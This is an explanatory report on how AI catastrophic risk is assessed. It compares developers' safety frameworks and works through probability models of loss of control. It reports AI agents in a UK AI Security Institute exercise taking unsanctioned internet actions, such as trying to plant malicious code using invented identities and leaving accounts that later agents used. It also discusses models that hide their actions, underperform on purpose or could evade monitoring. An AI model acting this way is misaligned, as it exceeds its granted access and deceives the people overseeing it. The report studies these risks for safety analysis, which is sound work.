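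The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had such a failure in a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which was common practice in such tests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

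Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents did not break out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which they ran. AISI knew they had internet access, which it intended them to use for downloading tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

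The runs also suggest that models with similar access are not equally risky, a difference that deployment context alone would not predict. AISI found unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

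### Agents that widen their own access

A capable agent may also change its deployment context. In the AISI exercise, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, which gave them affordances that no person had granted. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 obtained a security company's login details through the software it had published and used them to reach more of that company's systems. In both cases, a list of permissions drawn up before the test would have been incomplete by the end.

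Stix and colleagues expect this problem to grow. They predict a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause loss of control once something triggers it. People might keep giving the system more access, or the system might obtain it on its own. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They argue that this state would very probably lead to loss of control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that the system will never be misaligned or malfunction.

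That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of loss of control stayed at 1% a year, the cumulative chance would reach about 63% over a century. If better safeguards halved the yearly chance every year, starting from 1%, the cumulative chance would never reach 2%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the yearly chance or its trend. They recommend layers of safeguards to keep a trigger from leading to loss of control. These could lower the yearly chance if they improved faster than the systems' ability to get around them.

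This objection weakens the case for relying on permissions alone, but restricting them still helps, because an agent that starts with less access has to take more steps to cause harm, and each step gives people another chance to notice. AISI's security team first noticed the activity because of unusual network traffic, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, and AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result. A hospital group should therefore assume that the agent can eventually reach anything connected to its network, and keep at least one copy of the records on a disk disconnected from it.

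## Which factors current frameworks include and omit

Recovery and physical feasibility get little attention in published frameworks for AI risk. This section compares seven frameworks on six factors. Four of the factors come from the earlier sections. The other two are causes outside a single system, such as competition between developers, and recovery, meaning whether and how quickly people could repair the harm. For example, a disconnected backup does not make an accident less likely, but it lets the hospitals recover afterwards.

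Developers can use the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the companies' own policies. In the framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, assessors examine the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. The remaining two documents are not policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains what loss of control would require, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues, offers an estimation method that any developer could use.

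A factor is "central" if users of the framework must weigh it to reach the framework's decision, estimate or explanation. It is "mentioned" if the framework names it but users could reach that result without assessing it, and "absent" if the framework does not name it. For misuse, the first column includes the human attacker's aims.

| Framework | Objectives or propensities | Capabilities | Physical feasibility | Deployment context | Causes outside a single system | Recovery |
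| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Anthropic | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned |
| OpenAI | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Central | Mentioned | Absent |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Central | Central | Absent | Central | Mentioned | Absent |
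| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on loss of control | Central | Central | Absent | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Central | Mentioned | Absent |

Capabilities and deployment context are central to all current frameworks, though in the company policies deployment context mostly means safeguards. OpenAI, for example, will not release a model with a "High" capability until it judges the safeguards sufficient. In the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, the assessor starts from a system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances and follows the causal chain to effects on society.

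Frameworks differ in how they treat a model's propensity to cause harm. A harmful propensity is one of the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the threat source is one of the three parts of the Shanghai framework. Anthropic asks for evidence that its models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. At OpenAI, a team may use such evidence to argue that its safeguards are good enough, but it has other options, such as pointing to the model's limited access. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's policy breaks loss-of-control risk down into instrumental reasoning. That is closer to a capability than to a goal, since a model could be good at such reasoning without having any harmful use for it.

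None of the frameworks treats physical feasibility as a central factor. OpenAI's comes closest, in that it no longer tracks nuclear weapons as closely as biological ones, partly because an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment. The EU Code lists access to physical systems as a possible source of risk. Anthropic treats scarce expertise as the main barrier to developing novel biological or chemical weapons, which implies that a well-funded team could get the materials and equipment. That may be right for such a team, but it would be a poor assumption about beginners, since practical difficulties stopped nearly all the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

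Anthropic's framework is the only one in which a cause outside a single system, the actions of other developers, shapes the whole policy. Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the industry because, in its view, the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that the world could end up less safe if one company paused while others with weaker protections carried on. OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the competitor.

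Where the frameworks mention recovery, it is mostly as a criterion for deciding which harms to include. The EU Code lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics of a systemic risk, and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that *irreversibly* raises the odds of a catastrophe. None of the frameworks requires an assessor to find out how long repairs would take, or whether a hospital group that used the agent had a working backup.

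### The EU Code from sources to decision

The EU Code applies to developers of general-purpose models, not to organisations that use them, such as a hospital group. The developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure. The Code lists possible sources of risk for the developer to consider: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other conditions. The propensities include "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard for legal duties. The other conditions include the level of human oversight, the number of users and the vulnerability of the environment the model might affect.

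For each risk, the developer then works through these steps:

1. It writes scenarios in which the risk leads to harm.
2. It gathers background information, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model.
3. It models the pathways and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be as simple as "unlikely" with "high" impact.
4. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has set in advance, and leaves a safety margin in case the tests missed something or people get round the safeguards.
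5. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

The range of factors narrows at the fourth step. For the four compulsory risks, the acceptance criteria must include measurable tiers. The developer must define these tiers in terms of capabilities, but adding propensities or risk estimates is optional. A developer could therefore record poor human oversight as a source of risk at the start and then use a tier that depends only on how well the model writes exploits.

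A developer may still have to address the omitted factors when it justifies its tiers. It has to explain to the EU's AI Office why the tiers keep the risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would fail. If the explanation assumes that an engineer reviews the agent's work, an official can ask what happens when nobody does. But the Code contains no figure for an acceptable risk, so the developer argues that it has met a standard it chose itself.

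### From test scores to a release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI begins by choosing which capabilities to track. A capability qualifies if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is new if nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Three categories qualified in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because the harms did not fit its definition of severe.

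Each category has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for models that could create a new kind of danger. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target without help.

Before a release, testers run automated tests with pass marks OpenAI set in advance. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a closer study, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, another internal document sets out how the harm could happen in the proposed release, which safeguards address each route, and how well they work. The panel then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee.

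In 2026, OpenAI had to consider whether this procedure applied to GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person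 guiding each step.

The threshold made OpenAI apply stronger safeguards to Astra than to earlier models. But OpenAI could not use it to determine whether those safeguards were strong enough, because that depended on who would have access, how Astra behaved and what the monitoring would catch.

### Why capability thresholds came to dominate

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy paired levels of capability with the protections each would require, and the company promised to pause if it reached a level before the protections were ready. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and twelve have done so. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces how such frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. By the time the EU required tiers based on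 capability, most large developers already had something similar.

Developers had good reasons to focus on capability. They can test a model's capabilities before it has any customers, and they can commit in advance to a response. Low capability also made the safety argument simple. If a model cannot plan a serious cyberattack, its developer doesn't have to determine whether it would attempt one or predict what each customer will connect it to. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI explained that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked.

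This argument no longer applies once a model crosses the threshold. Every later model will probably cross it too, so the threshold no longer separates safer releases from more dangerous ones. The company then has to judge several things without the threshold as a guide.

OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it attaches no number to that phrase. The finding that a model has crossed a threshold is also partly a judgement, because the panel weighs how good the tests were as well as the scores. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet its legal obligations, adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out.

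A company can also change its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels since February 2026. Its policy still has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. But Anthropic now asks developers that reach a threshold for a strong argument that the risk is low, instead of a fixed set of protections. It does not think anyone can specify the right tests and protections so far ahead. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes an argument strong.

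The threshold for misaligned systems also combines factors that the other thresholds keep separate. A system reaches it if people rely on it heavily, if it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it has at least a moderate ability to act on its own and conceal what it is doing. The first two conditions concern deployment, so a company could cross this threshold by relying more on an existing model and giving it more access to sensitive assets.

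### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic makes the argument itself in its risk reports, which assess its models together with the company's protections. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on the models' limitations. It argued, among other things, that they had limited ability to do long software tasks and to reason in ways people could not read.

Propensity has a larger part in the update that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing. It still concluded that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own and was not good enough at deception to make the evidence worthless. It also described the safeguards that would limit the damage if these conclusions were wrong.

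The August report has a more formal structure. It covers eight pathways, including models that hold back effort on safety research, plant flaws in code to help later models, or copy themselves out of the company. For these pathways, Anthropic considers misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The risk from each is roughly

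P(the misalignment exists) × expected harm if nothing stops it × P(safeguards fail to stop it).

The argument relies on different terms for different kinds of misalignment. For known misalignment, the first term is high because Anthropic has seen examples, so the case for safety rests on the other two. Anthropic is only somewhat confident that its safeguards would work against unknown misalignment that affects most behaviour, so there it relies on the first term, which it considers very low because testers should have noticed something so widespread. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations is easier to miss, so Anthropic also argues that its models are not yet capable of completing the pathways.

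The argument about safeguards depends on several claims: a model that wanted to cause harm would probably try more than once, many of the attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors its models, its staff would notice at least one, and they would then prevent the harm. This is persuasive for a plan that needs many steps, but weaker for irreversible harm that a single attempt could cause, which Anthropic treats separately, and for a model that secretly works below its ability, which Anthropic accepts is hard to detect.

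Nearly all of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Suppose Anthropic had put the chance of severe hidden misalignment at 10% before looking. Finding nothing would lower that chance to about 0.6% if its monitoring would reveal such misalignment 95% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would reveal it 20% of the time. A clean record can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how well the model can undermine oversight without leaving evidence, an ability it would have reason to hide.

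In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic writes that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models has made it less confident that severe misalignment will not arise by accident. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the records of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Such a long lapse is a reason to put a higher value on the third term, at least until someone outside the company has checked the other safeguards.

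A critic can examine the report in much more detail than a threshold, because each term has its own evidence. But the report rates the terms in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so readers can't multiply them and compare the result with an acceptable level of risk. The claim that the eight pathways are enough is also hard to check, since it rests mostly on Anthropic not having thought of others.

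OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, when it knows least about the model's propensities, it relies most on sealed environments and monitoring. It relies more on alignment once people start using the model for real work.

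### How well companies model risk

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, published scores for twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework received 0% on a criterion it did not address and 100% on one it met in full.

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new science.

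Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta did best because it describes how specific catastrophes could happen. One of its scenarios is an automated attack on a company network with up-to-date software and strong login checks, and its framework lists capabilities that would make the attack possible. None of the twelve companies published probabilities or severity scores for its scenarios, or committed to updating its risk models with the results of adversarial testing. Almost none had a process for finding new kinds of risk.

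A good score for risk modelling does not imply good protection. xAI was second on risk modelling but scored 5% for how it would treat the risks, the lowest of the twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' published commitments rather than their conduct, so a company with careful private analysis and a short public document would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind overall, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

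Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy, before it introduced risk reports. The August 2026 report would probably improve its score on risk modelling, although the report still contains no numerical probabilities.

### How the law selects the factors

Legal definitions of harm exclude some factors before any assessment starts. The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If an older, weaker model could cause a hospital outage as easily as an advanced one, the risk of that outage arguably falls outside this definition, however many hospitals it would affect.

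California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and how it happens. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

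OpenAI uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in its governance framework, but in its *Preparedness Framework* severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 200 people would count under the governance framework but not under the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic declines to use SB 53's definition in its scaling policy and deals with that law in separate documents. In the policy, it reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

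Which factors matter most depends on the size of the harm. Few systems could kill thousands of people without unusual capabilities, so a framework for harm on that scale will naturally begin with capability. Many more systems could contribute to 50 deaths if a hospital, a power company or a railway gave them enough access. At that scale, examining permissions and backups would often be a better way to assess the risk than running another capability test.

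The words "single incident" leave out harm that accumulates. If agents at a thousand hospitals each caused one death in unrelated accidents, the total would be far above 50 but no incident would qualify. For the same reason, the definition excludes gradual disempowerment and much of the harm that comes from competition.

Whether a developer's framework has to cover a harm as a catastrophic risk depends on the listed conduct as much as on the numerical thresholds. Suppose an outage at the hospital group led to 60 deaths. If the agent had wiped the records after using a forbidden password to get past its restrictions, a prosecutor could argue that it had evaded its user's control, which would make the deaths count. If it had wiped the same records by mistake, with access that the group had given it, the same deaths probably would not count.

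## How the factors are combined into an estimate of risk

After choosing which harms and factors to count, a developer or regulator has to combine them into an estimate of risk. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does this only in words. Researchers who use numbers get very different estimates, partly because they disagree about the factors and partly because they combine them differently.

### Conditions that must all hold

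In a conjunctive model, the outcome occurs only if several conditions all hold. Carlsmith (2021) built the best-known one for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation. He set out the argument for catastrophe in steps so that people could dispute them one at a time. He assigns a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

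| Premise | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
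| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 · 0.80 · 0.40 · 0.65 · 0.40 · 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not quite fit the premises.

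Whether such systems become possible is a question about capability, and how hard it is to build ones that do not seek power is mostly a question about objectives. The incentives and the damage depend largely on what people choose to build and where they use it. Physical feasibility has no premise of its own, although it would affect whether people could still contain systems that had already done enormous damage. The last premise is a value judgement, because someone who expected AI systems to create a good future by themselves might not call the loss of human power a catastrophe.

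The two premises at 40% lower the total the most. Carlsmith expects testing to reveal many problems before release, unless a system hides its aims, and he thinks lawsuits and public anger would discourage companies from releasing systems they did not trust. He also sees a very big difference between $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of all human power. People might respond to early disasters by banning or redesigning the systems.

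The estimate is sensitive to modest changes in the probabilities of the premises. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for them, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not give new figures for the separate premises, so readers cannot tell which judgement changed. Raising the first five premises by 5 to 10 percentage points each would have been enough to produce the increase.

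### Does a longer list of steps lower the estimate?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a mistake in arguments that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his reasoning that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely, and a sceptic has a motive to lengthen the list. Yudkowsky's example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work.

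Suppose someone assigns a probability of 80% to each of six steps, for a total of 26% when multiplied. If every step is then split in two, each half-step needs a probability of about 89% to keep the total at 26%. If 89% feels overconfident and they assign 80% again, the total falls to 7%, although only the division into steps has changed.

Carlsmith accepts that the number of premises can distort the answer, and adds that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Someone who was told that unsafe systems were much easier to build than safe ones, and that companies badly wanted to build them, ought to become much more confident that some would do serious damage. If they raise their confidence too little, their overall estimate of risk will be too low.

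But he points out that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that a short list of premises can hide this. Someone who gives a single probability for "AI disempowers humanity", for example, may forget that people would have chances to respond. Evidence that one method is biased does not show that another is better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. The check is weak, as he more or less admits, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and tried to keep his figures consistent.

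In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers the same three questions very differently.

| Premise in the shorter version | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
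| The unsafe ones disempower people on the scale of an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Both men used the same three premises, so the number of premises cannot explain this gap. Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add, and the gap can be divided among the premises. About 55% of it comes from disagreement over whether unsafe systems would disempower people, 35% from the difficulty of building safe ones, and less than 10% from timing.

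Their exchange suggests why they differ so much on disempowerment. Soares thinks an AI could gain a decisive advantage through good enough reasoning alone, for instance by designing microscopic machines and hiring people online to do the first physical steps. Carlsmith replies that without such technologies, or unlimited hacking ability, it is harder to explain how an AI would gain that advantage. Much of the difference between 5% and 77% may therefore come from a dispute about physical feasibility, which neither version of the argument lists as a factor.

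### What independence assumes

Multiplying is always valid if each probability takes account of the steps before it. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A and B).

Errors arise when a modeller uses the ordinary rate of each event instead, which assumes that the events are independent.

Suppose a long outage at the hospital group requires three failures in the same year: the AI agent attempts a forbidden reset, the reviewing engineer lets it through, and the backup is unusable. Each occurs in 10% of years. If they are independent, all three occur together in 0.1% of years.

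Now suppose that the group carries out a hurried upgrade in 5% of years. The agent has a new and unfamiliar model, the engineers are overworked, and someone has left the backups half-moved, so each failure has an 80% chance. If each still occurs in 10% of years overall, its rate in the other years must be

(0.10 − 0.05 · 0.80) / 0.95 ≈ 0.063.

Within each kind of year, let the failures be independent. The chance that all three occur is then

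0.05 · 0.80³ + 0.95 · 0.063³ ≈ 0.026,

or about 2.6%. This is 26 times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the upgrade years. An auditor who measured the three failure rates separately would find 10% in both cases and see no difference.

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same result. The chance that the agent attempts the reset is 10%. Once it has, the chance that the engineer lets the reset through is 36% instead of 10%, because the attempt is a sign that an upgrade may be under way. If the engineer lets it through, the chance that the backup is unusable is 72%. The product of 10%, 36% and 72% is 2.6%.

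Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume, usually without justification, that their parameters are independent. But an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others, so the steps tend to become easier together. Including links between parameters would require experts to estimate them, and the number of possible pairwise links grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to keep models small. For the hospital group, asking one question about upgrades would improve the estimate more than adding a dozen steps.

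### Outcomes with several pathways

Carlsmith's premises describe one broad pathway, in which people deploy systems that seek power. He says that a catastrophe could occur even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He also leaves out harm from AI that empowers the wrong people. So even if every premise has the right probability, his figure is a lower bound on existential risk from AI.

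A disjunctive model includes several pathways to catastrophe, any one of which is enough. Kaj Sotala took this approach in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). An AI system might become independent by escaping or because its owners deliberately released it. A strong argument that it could not escape would not rule out deliberate release.

If five independent pathways each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is

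1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096,

or 9.6%. Simply adding them gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts the cases in which two or more occur once for each. For two pathways, the correction is to subtract the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Overlap between pathways hardly matters when they are rare and independent, but it matters a great deal when they share a cause or when the modeller has described one pathway twice. For example, a list of threats to the hospital records might include "the agent uses a password it was not given" and "the agent deletes live data", and the Friday-night reset belongs under both. The true total is 7.8% if two of the five entries describe the same events, and 2% if all five occur only together.

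A shared cause makes a conjunction, in which every failure must occur, more likely because the failures arrive together. It makes a disjunction, in which any one pathway is enough, less likely because the pathways occur in the same years. A modeller can avoid counting these overlaps twice by sorting pathways by a feature that no two share, such as the event that starts each one.

Long lists of pathways can inflate a disjunctive estimate, much as long chains of steps deflate a conjunctive one. Suppose each of 20 independent pathways has a true probability of 0.5%, so the chance that at least one occurs is 9.5%. If a forecaster gives each pathway 2%, being reluctant to go lower for anything that sounds plausible, the total becomes 33%. People who say that the case for catastrophe is "disjunctive" often give no figures, which makes this mistake hard to catch.

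### When one factor is zero

Some models multiply scores for factors such as capability, autonomy and access. The product is easy to calculate, but a zero for any factor makes the score zero. That is right only if the outcome cannot occur without that factor. Suppose the hospital group removes all the agent's access to live systems. The multiplied score would be zero, but the agent could still give an engineer a bad command, and the engineer could type it in.

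In their preprint, Sienicki and Sienicki object to this kind of multiplication and propose a separate function for each pathway. Every function includes capability, outside access and the weakness of safeguards, but the other inputs vary by pathway.

| Pathway | Additional inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomous misalignment | Autonomy, persistence, strategic competence, degree of misalignment |
| Misuse | Severity of the harmful use |
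| Organisational failure | The organisation's vulnerability |
| Competition | Pressure to deploy |

An AI system with no autonomy could then score low for misalignment and high for misuse. An input left out of a function may still matter in some cases, but the pathway can be described without it.

Factors can also strengthen each other. Wide access may do little harm when safeguards are good, and weak safeguards may do little harm when the agent can reach nothing important. To allow for this, Sienicki and Sienicki give an illustrative score for a pathway with factors z₁, z₂ and so on:

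score = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the exam formula. Each bᵢ sets the effect of one factor, and each bᵢⱼ sets the extra effect of two together. Take two factors that are either absent (0) or present (1), access and weak safeguards, with b₀ = −4, a coefficient of 1 for each and an interaction of 3. The score is 0.02 with neither, 0.05 with one and 0.73 with both. Without the interaction term, it would be only 0.12 with both.

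This curve has the opposite problem to multiplication, because it never reaches zero. If something is impossible, such as a command reaching an unplugged disk, the modeller has to add that restriction separately and justify it. The scores are also not probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how to combine the four pathways, because competition can weaken safeguards and misuse can involve autonomous systems.

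### Catastrophe, recovery and permanent loss

The preprint treats probability separately. Let K be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and let E be an existential outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. E either occurs along with K or occurs without it. These cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(E) = P(E and K) + P(E and not K).

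By the rule for conditional probabilities, P(E and K) = P(K) · P(E | K). Now let Q be the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome, given that the catastrophe happens. Then P(E | K) = 1 − Q, and

P(E) = P(K) · (1 − Q) + P(E and not K).

The first term is the probability of a catastrophe from which people do not recover. The second is the probability of permanent loss without a catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment. The equation holds for any pair of events because its derivation does not assume that they are independent.

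Suppose, using invented figures, that the catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening, that Q, the chance that its effects are not permanent, is 90%, and that permanent loss without a catastrophe has a 1% chance. The catastrophe then adds 0.4% to the risk of permanent loss, for a total of 1.4%. A model that covered only catastrophes would miss more than two thirds of that total. A model that used the 4% without Q would overstate the risk from catastrophes tenfold, because it would treat every catastrophe as permanent.

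Q is hard to estimate because survivors must not only avoid extinction but also keep or regain a workable civilisation and real influence over their future. A modeller can multiply the separate chances of avoiding these three outcomes only if the outcomes are independent, and a disaster bad enough to threaten one would probably threaten the others. A failure to recover by some chosen date also doesn't prove that the loss is permanent.

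Q can fall even when safety improves. In the example, 3.6 of the 4 percentage points of risk come from catastrophes that people would recover from. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the risk of these by 2 points and the risk of permanent catastrophes by 0.1 points. Q falls from 90% to 84%, so a regulator that judged the safeguard by Q alone would reject it, even though the risk of a permanent catastrophe falls from 0.4% to 0.3%.

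Sienicki and Sienicki do not calibrate this framework. They give no coefficients, probabilities or method for converting a pathway's score into a value for P(K). The equation for P(E) is true by definition, so it cannot be evidence that the risk is high or low, but it shows that recovery needs a separate estimate.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers keep track of these combinations with standard diagrams, such as fault trees and event trees. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made the first large-scale use of both.

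A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its causes. The hospital group would put "no patient records for days" at the top. An AND gate goes below it, because the harm requires losing both the live records and the backup. An OR gate goes below "live records lost", because a reset by the agent, a ransomware attack or a fire would be enough on its own. Analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm. With a separate backup, every cut set contains at least two failures. If the backup shares storage with the live records, the reset alone is a cut set, and the diagram shows that the backup gives no protection against it.

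An event tree runs forward from one event and branches at each safeguard. Suppose 20 updates fail each year. The agent attempts a forbidden reset after 5% of them, and the engineer misses 10% of the attempts, so the agent wipes the live records about once in ten years. If a separate backup then works 90% of the time, the group can expect a short outage about every 11 years and a long one about once a century. A fault tree would have focused only on the long outage. The event tree includes both, which helps if the group also wants to know how often it will depend on its backup.

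In a Bayesian network, each uncertain quantity is a node, and arrows run from a node to the nodes whose probabilities depend on it. The hurried upgrade would be a node with arrows to all three failures, and the estimated chance of a long outage that year would then be 2.6% rather than 0.1%. Staff can also update the estimates as evidence arrives. If they learn that the agent has attempted a forbidden reset, the chance that an upgrade is under way rises from 5% to 40%, and the chance of a long outage rises from 2.6% to 26%. They could respond to the higher outage risk by checking the backup that evening.

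The number of probabilities a network requires grows quickly with the number of conditions each node depends on. If a node depends on three yes-or-no conditions, the modeller must supply a probability for each of 8 combinations. With ten conditions, there are 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network can represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other only if the modeller adds a new set of nodes for every period.

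### Expected damage or a threshold

Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals for using such tools on AI. Members of their group worked on both proposals, so the comparison is not independent.

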